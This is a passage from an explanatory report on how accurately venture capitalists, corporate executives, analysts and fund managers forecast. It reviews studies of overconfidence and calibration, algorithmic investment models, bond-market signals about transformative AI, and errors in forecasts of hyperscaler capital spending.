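The firm separately scored each company's team, market, product and prospects for a sale or another funding round. A high team score predicted that a company would raise $1 million, but not that it would raise $10 million or survive. The product score better predicted survival and larger funding rounds. Companies with high scores for both product and market were roughly three times as likely to raise at least $25 million. But only about 27 of the scored companies raised that much, and Jang and Kaplan compared several scores with many outcomes, so the pattern might not hold at another firm.

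Jang and Kaplan's results don't necessarily contradict those of Kerr and colleagues, because a firm can be good at rejecting bad companies and still have little idea which of its investments will do best. Kerr and colleagues looked only at deals that the firm had funded. Those companies had all impressed the partners, so their scores probably differed little. Suppose scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4 among all the start-ups a firm considers. If the firm funds the 1% with the highest scores, the correlation among the funded companies falls to about 0.13, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with 100 investments.

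Neither firm's scores were probabilities. A score of eight out of ten for a company's team doesn't mean an 80% chance of success, so these records can't show whether the partners were overconfident.

### Comparisons with algorithms

Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, compared French venture capitalists with a statistical model. They used official data on four groups of companies founded between 1998 and 2010, 121,936 in all, most of which never had venture capital. They trained the model on the first three groups, using only information available when each company began, and tested it on the fourth.

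Investors often backed companies that the model also ranked highly. The median venture-backed company ranked above 83% of all companies in predicted chance of a successful sale or listing. But investors also backed companies that the model correctly predicted would do badly, and missed others that it correctly predicted would do well. Dropping the half of their companies that the model ranked lowest would have raised the average return multiple by an estimated 40%, and investing only in the model's top 1% would have raised it by nearly 200%. Lyonnet and Stern had to estimate many of these returns because most of the companies never sold shares to outside investors.

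Stereotypes may explain part of the gap. Compared with the normal rate of funding, male founders were 1.4 times as likely to get money as their prospects justified, founders in Paris twice as likely, and graduates of elite schools three times as likely. All three groups did succeed more often, but investors gave these traits too much weight.

An investor who starts from what successful founders look like can easily overestimate how likely similar founders are to succeed. Suppose 500 of 10,000 founders attended elite schools, and 100 founders succeed, including 25 of the elite graduates. The elite graduates' success rate is 5%, compared with about 0.8% for everyone else, so an elite degree is useful information but far from a guarantee. Elite graduates may still seem like a very safe choice to an investor who sees that they are only 5% of founders but 25% of the successes.

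The main objection to Lyonnet and Stern is that investors can't fund companies they never see. Jang and Kaplan point out that the French data don't show which companies investors considered. Many founders don't want venture capital, and some would have chosen a different investor. Lyonnet and Stern partly answer this by limiting the model to the industries and places where venture capitalists were already investing. Its best choices would still have raised the estimated return multiple by 50%. The model also separated good companies from bad ones among those that had received venture capital and so had clearly wanted it.

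Diag Davenport reached a harsher conclusion about American investors in a 2022 paper. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* reproduces, about half of the investments in more than 16,000 start-ups were predictably bad, meaning that an algorithm expected them to return less than easily available alternatives. He puts the cost at ten percentage points of return, or more than $900 million on about $9 billion of investment. He also found signs that investors relied too much on founders' backgrounds.

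According to Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments*, the start-ups had taken part between 2009 and 2016 in leading accelerator and incubator programmes, which train and advise young companies. Davenport took his data from PitchBook, a commercial database. Jang and Kaplan object that PitchBook contains what is known about a company now, which may differ from what investors could have known when they invested. If someone has updated a founder's biography or a product description since the company succeeded, an algorithm can appear to predict the success when its data already reflect it. Davenport says he used only information known at the time, so the dispute is about whether PitchBook makes that possible. The French data are less prone to this problem because the founders answered the survey when their companies were new.

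Investors told Davenport that an algorithm can't see the passion in a founder's eyes. He considers this view overconfident, and said in Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* that investors who already earn good returns find it hard to see how much more they could have made.

*VCBench* (Rick Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a similar test, using 9,000 anonymised profiles to see how well they predict which founders had a major success. It estimates that 1.9% of founders in the wider market have one, compared with about 5.5% of those whom leading venture firms choose. Most of the nine models tested did better than the investors, after an adjustment for the larger share of successes in the test. But the models may have read about these founders in training. Removing names makes the founders harder to recognise, but a distinctive career can still identify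 them. A stronger test would use companies whose results nobody knows yet.

The studies differ in what they can show about overconfidence:

| Study | What the investors supplied | What the study can test |
|---|---|---|
| Zacharakis and Shepherd | predictions about written cases, and how sure they were | calibration, in an artificial task |
| Graves and Ringuest | anticipated returns | overestimation, if investors truly expected those returns |
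| Kerr and colleagues | scores for funded companies | discrimination among companies the firm already liked |
| Jang and Kaplan | scores and funding decisions | discrimination across a whole list of candidates |
| Lyonnet and Stern | funding decisions | discrimination, and the weight investors give to each trait |
| Davenport | funding decisions | discrimination, and whether better alternatives existed |

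Bad discrimination and bad calibration can have the same cause. An investor who overestimates the value of an elite degree will rank founders badly and also give elite graduates too high a chance of success. But funding decisions show only how investors ranked the founders. The French investors would have funded an elite graduate first whether they thought the graduate had a 6% or a 60% chance of success.

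### Persistent skill or early luck

An investor with a long record of success might reasonably be confident, and some records are much better than others. In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) collected data on more than 100,000 people at American venture firms. Only 38% of those who had made any investments were ever credited with a successful one. The top 5% produced about 90% of net profits, and the top 1%, about 120 people, produced 57%.

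Luck alone could produce much of this concentration. If many equally skilled investors each made ten investments, each with a 1% chance of an enormous profit, fewer than 10% of the investors would make all the enormous profits. Success also tends to repeat, which is better evidence of skill. Jackson and Strebulaev found that an investor with five earlier successes was about seven percentage points more likely to succeed with the next investment, 47% above the average rate.

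But success can also repeat because founders want famous investors. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2017) studied American venture firms' investments from 1961 to 2006. About 15% of the investments ended with a stock-market listing. Each extra listing among a firm's first five investments predicted a 13% higher listing rate among its next 50, or about two percentage points.

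About half of this persistence in firms' success came from their continuing to invest in the same regions, industries and stages. To test whether skill explained the rest, Nanda and colleagues looked at how other firms' investments in the same state, industry and year had performed. Those results can't depend on the first firm's skill at choosing or helping companies, but they predicted its early success, and the part of that success they explained was just as persistent. Firms that had started in a successful industry and region showed no special ability to find the next one.

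Early success changed the deals that venture capital firms could get. Successful firms moved away from first funding rounds, where start-ups are hardest to judge, and joined larger groups of investors. Their advantage over the industry average shrank over time.

Jackson and Strebulaev found more direct evidence that reputation helps. They compared venture capitalists who narrowly made the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's annual ranking of 100 top venture capitalists, with those who narrowly missed it. Those on the list had about 10% more success than average over the next few years, mostly in new investments. The companies they had already invested in did no better, so the list probably helped them get into good deals. The comparison is imperfect because Jackson and Strebulaev had to reconstruct the magazine's method, and their version correctly identified the Americans on the list only about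 60% of the time.

Venture capitalists may still be skilled at choosing start-ups. Nanda and colleagues compared firms with one another, so their results would look the same if all the firms were equally good at choosing. The firm that Jang and Kaplan studied could be much better than chance without being better than its competitors. But an investor who credits their own judgment for an advantage that comes from reputation will expect to do well where reputation doesn't help, such as when judging an unfamiliar technology.

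Investors would struggle to discover this mistake from their own results. Suppose an investor's true success rate is 20%, compared with an average of 15%. The investor would need about 430 investments to have an 80% chance of confirming that difference with a standard statistical test. The Chicago firm, which makes many small investments, had made just over 140 in roughly its first nine years.

Confident investors may also find it easier to raise money, whether or not their confidence is justified. Ben Amor and Kooli's *Does overconfidence affect venture capital firms' investment?* (2023) measures overconfidence with an index built from American venture firms' successful sales and stock-market listings between 2000 and 2019. Firms with higher scores raised more follow-on funds and took less time to raise new money.

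Pension funds and other clients may mistake confidence for skill, or confident firms may ask for money sooner. The index may also partly measure past success, which attracts clients by itself. The sample includes only investments that ended in a sale or listing, so it provides little evidence about firms that were confident in investments that failed. But if clients do reward confidence, a firm that gives them honest probabilities may lose business to one that doesn't, and competition won't necessarily remove overconfident investors.

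### Remedies

Zacharakis and Shepherd suggest three remedies: imagining how one's assumptions could be wrong, recording the reasons for a decision when making it, and using a statistical aid. Only the statistical aid has been tested directly on venture capitalists.

Zacharakis and Meyer built a model from the factors that venture capitalists had said mattered most, and gave it the same information as the 53 investors in their experiment. The model was more accurate than 52 of them and tied with the other. A second model, which other researchers had built from the records of 36 high-technology companies, beat more than half of the investors.

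The first model used the investors' own criteria, so its advantage was consistency. An investor who knows a founder may overlook a weak product, but the model gives the product the same weight every time. However, Zacharakis and Meyer tested the models on written cases and measured how accurately they predicted success or failure, not how well they identified the most profitable companies.

Lyonnet and Stern cite Bonelli (2023), who found that venture firms that rely on data are better at avoiding failures but less likely to find the biggest successes. That trade-off can reduce returns when a few companies produce most of the gains. Suppose a traditional firm invests equally in 100 companies, of which 60 return nothing, 37 return 1.5 times the stake and three return 40 times. It gets back about 1.76 times its money. A more careful firm has only 50 failures, with 49 companies returning 1.5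 times the stake and one returning 40 times. It is right more often but gets back only about 1.14 times its money.

Researchers have tested the other remedies mainly on people who are not venture capitalists. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that people answering general-knowledge questions were better calibrated when they wrote down reasons their answer might be wrong. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability improved volunteers' Brier scores by about 6–11% in a tournament on world events. The volunteers answered many questions that resolved within months, so they got feedback much faster than an investor who waits ten years.

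A venture firm could easily test its partners' judgment. Before each investment, every partner would estimate the chance that the company will return at least ten times the stake, and perhaps give a range for its revenue in three years. The partners would also do this for some of the companies the firm rejects, since otherwise it couldn't learn what it had missed. Once the firm had enough results, it could adjust the partners' estimates to match how often such companies had succeeded.

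The firm would have to choose its forecasting questions carefully. In Jang and Kaplan's data, team scores predicted whether a company would raise another $1 million, but they did not predict larger successes. Forecasts about the next $1 million are appealing because they can be checked quickly, but partners who learned only from early funding rounds would become more confident in their judgement of founders and might choose worse companies as a result.

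No published trial seems to have tested whether writing down forecasts and scoring them raises a venture firm's returns, and few firms appear close to trying this. Only about one in ten venture capitalists reports analysing past investments quantitatively, and nearly half say they often make decisions on gut feeling.

### From small cheques to billion-dollar rounds

The firm in Jang and Kaplan's study initially invested an average of about $110,000 in each company. OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than 350,000 times as large, so the study's results can't simply be applied to rounds of that size.

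An investor who considers thousands of unknown start-ups has to find the few that might succeed, so discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, matters most. The leading AI developers are already well known, so the main difficulty for their investors is deciding what the companies are worth.

Very high valuations also leave less room for error. A company worth $5 million can return 100 times its price by growing to $500 million, if it issues no new shares. A company worth $1 trillion would have to grow to $100 trillion, close to the world's yearly economic output. If a large developer's success would return only three times the stake, an investor needs a one-in-three chance of success to break even on average, compared with one in ten for a start-up that could return ten times. An investor who estimates a 40% chance of success when the true chance is 20% would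 therefore still make money on average from the start-up, but lose money on the large developer.

Investors in large rounds have better information, such as audited accounts and years of sales figures, which should help, though perhaps not by much. Venture capitalists who invest in later stages report that 33% of their companies meet projections, compared with 26% for early-stage investors. If Zacharakis and Shepherd's result holds outside the laboratory, the extra information could raise investors' confidence more than their accuracy.

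The evidence about founders probably applies best to new AI companies that have little else to show. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati had founded a few months earlier, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had released a product. Its investors were mostly betting on the team. A team score that failed to predict success for software start-ups in the Midwest might still predict it for a research laboratory, where a few scarce experts can determine whether the company has a product.

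A large investment may also be weaker evidence of what an investor believes than a small one. About a decade ago, more than 90% of venture capitalists in a large survey said that unicorns, private companies valued at over $1 billion, were overvalued. Those who had invested in a unicorn were just as likely to say so as those who hadn't. Some of these investors may have bought earlier at lower prices, or had rights that made their shares safer than the headline valuation implied. Others may have expected to sell to someone more optimistic.

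## How well executives and financial markets predict

Large companies and the investors who buy their shares and bonds provide far more of AI's funding than venture capitalists. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone plan to spend more than twice as much in 2026 as private investors worldwide put into AI companies in 2025. The evidence is also better for executives' calibration than for venture capitalists', because thousands of finance executives have given researchers forecast ranges that can be checked against the outcomes.

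### Finance chiefs' forecasts of the stock market

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, researchers at Duke University asked American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, what the S&P 500 index of large companies would return over the next year. Each executive gave a best guess and a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed 13,346 of these forecasts in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013).

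Only 36% of the executives' predicted ranges contained the actual return. The return was below the range in about 31% of cases and above it in 33%, so the executives were too sure of themselves but not especially optimistic. Their ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide. Covering the middle 80% of yearly returns since 1950 would have required a range of 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave one that wide.

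A later study with more years of data, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), also found that the executives' forecasts were right on average but their ranges were much too narrow. According to Benefits Canada, the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, but returns had a standard deviation of 17.1 points and the executives' ranges implied only 5.5. If returns follow a bell curve, 80% ranges that narrow will contain the actual return only about 32% of the time, even when they are centered on the true average, so overprecision alone can explain nearly all the misses.

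Boutros and colleagues found that the executives learned from their mistakes, but slowly. After a miss, they gave wider ranges that were still far too narrow. They also gave wider ranges when markets were volatile, but returns varied even more at those times, and fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained the outcome.

The 13,346 forecasts were not independent. Hundreds of executives predicted the same number each quarter, so one crash could make nearly all of them wrong together. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap between quarters, and the gap between 36% and 80% was still more than five times the standard error. Only 5–8% of the executives they invited took part, but they found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply. Executives at bigger companies did slightly better, with 38% of their ranges containing the outcome.

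Predicting the stock market isn't a finance chief's job, so in 2007 the researchers also asked finance chiefs for ranges for the return on their own companies' investments. Those ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 36.5 for companies' yearly returns on invested capital. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a return averaged over a project's life should vary less than one year's return. But executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects.

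Underestimating how much returns could vary can lead a company to borrow too much, even if its average forecast is right. Suppose a finance chief correctly expects a data centre to return 10%. If she thinks the standard deviation is 5 points, she will put the chance of losing money at about 2%. If it is really 15 points, the chance is about 25%.

Ben-David and colleagues found that companies with more overprecise finance chiefs invested modestly more and had modestly more debt. Companies invested an average of 8.7% of their assets a year, and those whose finance chief gave ten-year forecast ranges one standard deviation narrower than average invested an extra 0.6% of assets. Investment also rose after an overprecise finance chief took office. The researchers say they can't show that overprecision caused these differences, because a company that plans to expand may choose a confident finance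 chief.

### What executives' stock options suggest about their beliefs

Chief executives rarely answer forecasting surveys, so economists have tried to infer their confidence from how they manage their own money. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate developed the standard method in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), a study of 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994.

Companies often pay executives in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price for up to ten years. Suppose an executive can buy shares at $60 and the price has risen to $100. She can exercise an option, sell the share and keep $40, but if she waits and the price falls by 40%, she gets nothing. An outside investor could spread that risk over many companies, but an executive's salary, reputation and existing shares all depend on one company, and she can't sell the options.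 A cautious executive should therefore exercise early once the gain is large.

In one version of the test, Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they kept options with five years left to run while the share price was at least 67% above the exercise price. Investment at these executives' companies depended more on available cash than it did at other companies, particularly if the company would otherwise have had to issue shares. Malmendier and Tate argue that an executive who thinks the market undervalues the company dislikes selling new shares cheaply, so the company invests freely when it has cash and cuts back when it doesn't.

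A second study, *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), found that executives classified as overconfident had 65% higher odds of buying another company. When they announced a purchase, their companies' shares fell by 0.9% on average, compared with about 0.1% for companies run by other executives. Investors evidently thought the overconfident executives were overpaying.

But there are other reasons to keep an option:

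- The executive may know good news that the market doesn't. Malmendier and Tate checked this and found that on average the executives would have done just as well by exercising earlier and buying a share index.
- The executive may enjoy risk, or have enough other wealth not to worry about it.
- Exercising might look like a loss of faith, so an executive may wait in order to reassure shareholders.
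- Tax can make it worth delaying.

The method also has a built-in bias, because an executive can be classed as overconfident only if the company's share price has risen a lot. Some of those executives may simply run successful companies, which have more money to invest. Researchers adjust for past performance, but probably not perfectly.

Even if the method works, it measures a different error from the one in the Duke surveys. An executive who keeps options too long overestimates the future share price, whereas the finance chiefs' forecasts were about right on average.

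The method is hard to apply to the people now spending most on AI. Hyperscalers pay executives mostly in shares, and a founder such as Mark Zuckerberg may also keep his to retain control of Meta. How the companies raise money isn't much better evidence of overconfidence. Executives who thought their shares were far too cheap would rather borrow than issue new ones, and hyperscalers have been borrowing heavily. But a well-calibrated executive might also borrow, because interest is tax-deductible and lenders charge these companies little.

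### Whether overconfident executives innovate more

Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe used Malmendier and Tate's measure of overconfidence in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (2011). They counted large American companies' patents between 1980 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. When an overconfident chief executive took over, the weighted count rose by roughly a quarter to a third. The increase was larger in more competitive industries.

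*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), by David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh, covers companies from 1993 to 2003. It measures overconfidence from executives' stock options and from how newspapers described each executive. Companies with overconfident executives had more volatile share prices. They also spent more on research and produced more patents and citations per dollar of research spending, but the greater innovation appeared only in innovative industries.

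The higher output per dollar matters because overconfident executives could have produced more patents just by spending more. But a company with promising research may look for a bold executive to exploit it, in which case the research would explain both the hiring and the patents. Patents also aren't necessarily profitable, so the studies are stronger evidence that overconfidence produces useful knowledge than that it makes shareholders richer.

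*The Positive Role of Overconfidence and Optimism in Investment Policy* (Gervais, Heaton and Odean, 2002) gives a theoretical reason why shareholders might gain from a manager's overconfidence too. Shareholders own many companies and can tolerate one failure, but a manager has only one employer. A manager with accurate beliefs will therefore be too cautious from the shareholders' point of view and spend too long gathering information, and overconfidence can offset that caution.

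In a version of their model, a company has $500 million and can invest all of it in a project that will return either $1 billion or nothing. The manager has seen evidence that puts the chance of success at 80%. He can invest now or wait until he knows the outcome, but a competitor may take the project while he waits. Investing now brings an expected profit of $300 million. Waiting brings $400 million multiplied by the chance that the project is still available, so shareholders want him to wait only if that chance is above 75%.

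Suppose the manager is cautious, and his satisfaction grows with the square root of the company's final value. The table shows how his decision depends on how much he trusts the evidence.

| Who decides | Believed chance of success | Waits if the chance that the project stays available exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 80% | 75% |
| Cautious manager, well calibrated | 80% | 40% |
| Cautious manager, moderately overconfident | 91% | 76% |
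| Cautious manager, very overconfident | 97% | 93% |

A moderately overconfident manager does almost exactly what shareholders want, because his overconfidence offsets his aversion to risk. A very overconfident manager invests too soon. Gervais and colleagues conclude that extreme overconfidence always harms the company, but that shareholders may sometimes prefer a moderately overconfident manager to a more able, well-calibrated one, because paying the well-calibrated manager to take more risk may cost more.

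The argument works only if the manager would otherwise be too cautious. Hyperscalers' chief executives say publicly that spending too little is the greater danger, and a founder who controls a company doesn't have to fear dismissal after a failure. If such executives are already as willing to take risks as their shareholders, any overconfidence will lead them to invest too much or too early. The model also assumes the company has no debt. Lenders don't share in the gains from success, so they would have no reason to want a bolder manager.

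Gervais and colleagues also explain why experience may not correct executives' overconfidence. Executives rarely make big investment decisions, and they wait years for the results. Promotion doesn't help much either, since companies promote people whose risks turned out well, and those people tend to credit their own skill. A company that opens a data centre every month would learn quickly about construction costs, but it would still have to wait to learn what customers will pay in 2032.

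### Analysts' growth forecasts

Investors also rely on stock analysts' forecasts of how fast companies' earnings will grow. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer tested those forecasts on American shares from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s. For each December in that period, they sorted companies by the growth analysts forecast over the next three to five years.

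Shares in the 10% of companies with the highest forecasts for earnings growth returned about 3% on average over the following year, while shares in the 10% with the lowest forecasts returned about 15%. Analysts had expected earnings per share in the top group to grow by about 39% a year, but actual growth was about 11%. Lower risk does not easily explain the top group's low returns, because its shares were more volatile.

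Bordalo and colleagues argue that analysts overreact to real information. Fast-growing companies are more likely than others to become the next Google, but most won't. Analysts overestimate the chance of that outcome because it is much more common among fast growers than among other companies, much as venture capitalists give too much weight to an elite degree.

One test for overreaction compares the change in a forecast with the error that follows:

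actual growth − new forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast)

If analysts use news correctly, *b* is zero, because nobody could improve a forecast by knowing which way it had moved. If *b* is negative, forecasts that have risen tend to be too high. For example, an analyst might raise a forecast from 15% to 35% after an excellent year, when the news justified raising it only to 20%. Bordalo and colleagues found a negative *b*. Random errors can also make *b* negative, since a forecast that is too high by accident has usually just risen. But random errors wouldn't explain why the most optimistic forecasts follow several years of fast growth.

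Analysts may publish forecasts they don't believe, because their employers often want business from the companies they cover. But the low returns suggest that investors took the forecasts seriously and paid too much for the stocks. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024), the same four economists found that high forecasts of long-term growth for the S&P 500 as a whole were also followed by disappointing earnings and low returns.

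Analysts have overestimated companies that had grown very fast for a few years, and many AI companies fit that description. That is a reason to expect AI companies as a group to disappoint, although some earlier companies of this kind did become enormous. Analysts can also expect too little from a boom, and they have often underestimated hyperscalers' AI capital spending.

### What professional investors say about AI

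Bank of America's monthly survey for October 2026 covered 161 fund managers who together managed $453 billion. About 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to 智通财经's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026). A net 37% were overweight in technology shares, the highest level since August 2020.

An investor is overweight in technology if it makes up more of their portfolio than of the index they use for comparison. 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) explains that the net overweight figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. A figure of 37% therefore doesn't mean managers had 37% of their money in technology.

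In November, investors' net overweight in tech fell to 12%, the biggest monthly drop since June 2006, as John (2026) reported for Reuters in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. A record 38% said companies were investing too much, and 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. The share who chose an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk (an unlikely event that would do great damage) rose from 23% in October to 34%, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026).

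The managers hadn't become cautious about everything. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that they held only 3.6% of their assets in cash and just 3% predicted a recession. When asked for the most likely source of a credit crisis, 38% chose hyperscalers' bonds and 30% chose private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

These answers show that many of AI's shareholders doubt the spending, but they don't show whether the managers are well calibrated. If a manager "expects" anything that seems more likely than not, then when 52% of managers expect a cut, the average probability across all managers could be anywhere from about 26% to about 76%. It would be about 26% if those who expect a cut were barely more than 50% sure and the others thought it impossible, and about 76% if those who expect a cut were certain and the others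 put it just under 50%.

The question about tail risk is even less useful for this purpose, because managers answer it by picking the biggest risk, and a manager could pick an AI bubble while giving it a 5% chance. The October question has a different problem, because two managers who see the same fall in prices in 2027 might disagree about whether there had been a bubble.

The capex question will at least have a clear answer by May 2027. But it is a single event, so to test calibration, Bank of America would need each manager's probabilities for many such questions.

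Managers who worry about a bubble but keep their technology shares are not necessarily overconfident. A manager who sees a 45% chance that the shares will fall by 40% and a 55% chance that they will rise by 40% expects an average gain of 4%, and might reasonably hold them. Other managers may think the shares are overpriced but fear losing clients if they sell too early, because clients compare their returns with an index that is full of technology companies.

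Some investors have profited from a bubble. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) that hedge funds had invested heavily in technology shares before the 2000 crash. The funds tended to sell each company's shares before their price collapsed, and so avoided much of the fall.

But not all managers can sell before the others, so if most of those in the survey believe they will, many are wrong, which is overplacement. The survey has no question about this, although the managers' low cash holdings are consistent with confidence that they can sell.

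### What interest rates imply about transformative AI

Share prices reflect both beliefs about AI and beliefs about which companies will profit from it. In a 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), which should reflect how people expect the whole economy to change. They focused on "transformative" AI, which would either make economic growth much faster or threaten human survival.

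People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who think they may soon be dead also have less reason to save. Lenders would have to offer savers more in either case, so interest rates should rise. Economists write the relationship roughly as

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *γ* × expected growth − an allowance for uncertainty

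Here *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Ignoring the other terms, if impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the rate is about 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate is about 11%.

Chow and colleagues concluded from the low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans at the time that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops the theory behind this argument. They also found that countries with faster growth tend to have higher real interest rates over the medium term.

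Low interest rates are stronger evidence against a high chance of transformative AI than against a small one. Suppose a dollar is worth almost nothing to a lender after transformation or extinction, because the lender will be very rich or dead. If the chance that either happens before a bond matures is *p*, the bond's yearly yield should rise by about −ln(1 − *p*) divided by the number of years to maturity.

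| Chance before the bond matures | Extra yearly yield, 10-year bond | Extra yearly yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

Long-term US government bonds yielded about 4.25% on average in 2023 and 2024, before subtracting inflation. If the theory is right, a 50% chance of transformation within ten years would have added 6.9 points, which is more than the entire yield, so investors did not think it was that likely. But they could have given it a 10% chance over 30 years without a detectable effect, because that would have added only 0.4 points, and yields often move that much for other reasons.

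Other economists doubt the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can give people things they couldn't buy before at any price, as well as more of what they already have. If AI leads to drugs that add 20 healthy years of life, people may want to save more now to afford them, which would push interest rates down.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, AI replaces workers, and each household controls a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to be rich by then, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. If his model is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative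 AI soon.

A newer approach is to measure how bond yields change after AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if each release made transformative AI seem closer.

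The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Removing any one, two or three releases didn't change the pattern. In the simplest model, the fall means good news about AI made investors expect slower consumption growth, or a smaller chance of either extinction or unlimited abundance.

A less strange explanation is that good AI news may shift wealth towards people who save a lot, and they may put some of it into government bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that faster growth also makes American government debt safer. It cites official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster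 growth would have the opposite effect, so investors who become more optimistic about AI might accept a lower yield.

The pattern also depends on which models researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's list. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the 24 closed releases but rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero.

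Björkegren's result makes it less likely that yields were responding to AI progress in general, since open and closed models use similar technology. Investors may expect the profits from each to go to different people, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, but Andrews and Farboodi did find one using a different list of releases.

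Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but they can't tell whether investors expect it to make people richer. They cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who inferred from technology companies' AI spending, rather than bond yields, that the economy would grow fast, though with a lot of uncertainty. Executives may be more optimistic than bond investors. But if they are spending mainly to protect their existing businesses, their spending implies more growth than they expect.

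## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Share prices and bond yields reflect beliefs about many things besides AI. A forecast with a number and a date is easier to judge because anyone can check it against what happened. Enough of those dates have now passed to compare optimists with sceptics on four subjects: how much hyperscalers would spend, how much AI developers would earn, how well AI systems would do on tests, and when some larger change would arrive.

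Optimists and sceptics have both made big mistakes, but the direction of their errors depends on the subject. Analysts expected too little spending, AI developers usually earned more than they had predicted, and panels of forecasters underestimated AI's test scores. But funders who named a year when AI would overtake people were too early, as was a prominent sceptic who named a year when spending would level off.

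### Capital spending

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts forecast, on average, that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by about 20% that year. It grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that the average forecast for 2026 spending rose by $127 billion, to $667 billion, after the companies' fourth-quarter results, so analysts must have expected about $540 billion in January.

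The outcomes in the table come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Each dollar forecast for 2024 and 2025 is Vanguard's figure for the previous year plus 20%. The 2026 outcome is still partly an estimate.

| Who | When | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | January 2024 | about $185 billion in 2024 | $241 billion | outcome 30% higher |
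| Analysts' consensus | January 2025 | about $289 billion in 2025 | $416 billion | outcome 44% higher |
| Analysts' consensus | January 2026 | about $540 billion in 2026 | about $777 billion | outcome 44% higher |

Forecasts made two years ahead were much further off. When the consensus forecast for 2026 was about $518 billion, apparently in autumn 2025, Barton noted in *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* that it had risen 65% since the start of the year. Analysts therefore started 2025 expecting about $314 billion for 2026, and the companies are spending roughly two and a half times that.

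Simply assuming that spending would keep growing at the previous year's rate would have produced better forecasts in two of the three years. This crude rule would have forecast $377 billion for 2025 and $718 billion for 2026, and the outcomes were only 10% and 8% higher. But the rule fails when a trend turns. It would have predicted $193 billion for 2023, when spending slipped to $154 billion, and then missed the jump in 2024, so analysts who had just seen a year without growth had some reason to be careful.

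Analysts were also underestimating hyperscalers' spending before the current boom. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) compared forecasts over more than a decade and found that analysts raised their first estimates by an average of 33%. For the 2027 financial year, they had already raised them by 183%.

Capital spending is a cost, so forecasts that underestimated it don't mean that investors were too gloomy about AI. Shareholders who trusted the consensus forecast expected the hyperscalers to have much more spare cash than they do now. Alphabet had said it would spend no more than $190 billion in 2026. In July it said it might spend $205 billion, and its shares fell 7% the next day.

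The companies also spent more than they had said they would. Their plans for 2026 totaled about $640 billion in January, including an estimate for Microsoft, and $720–740 billion in October, by Fitzgerald's count. Since managers decide how much to spend, this is more a change of plan than a bad forecast.

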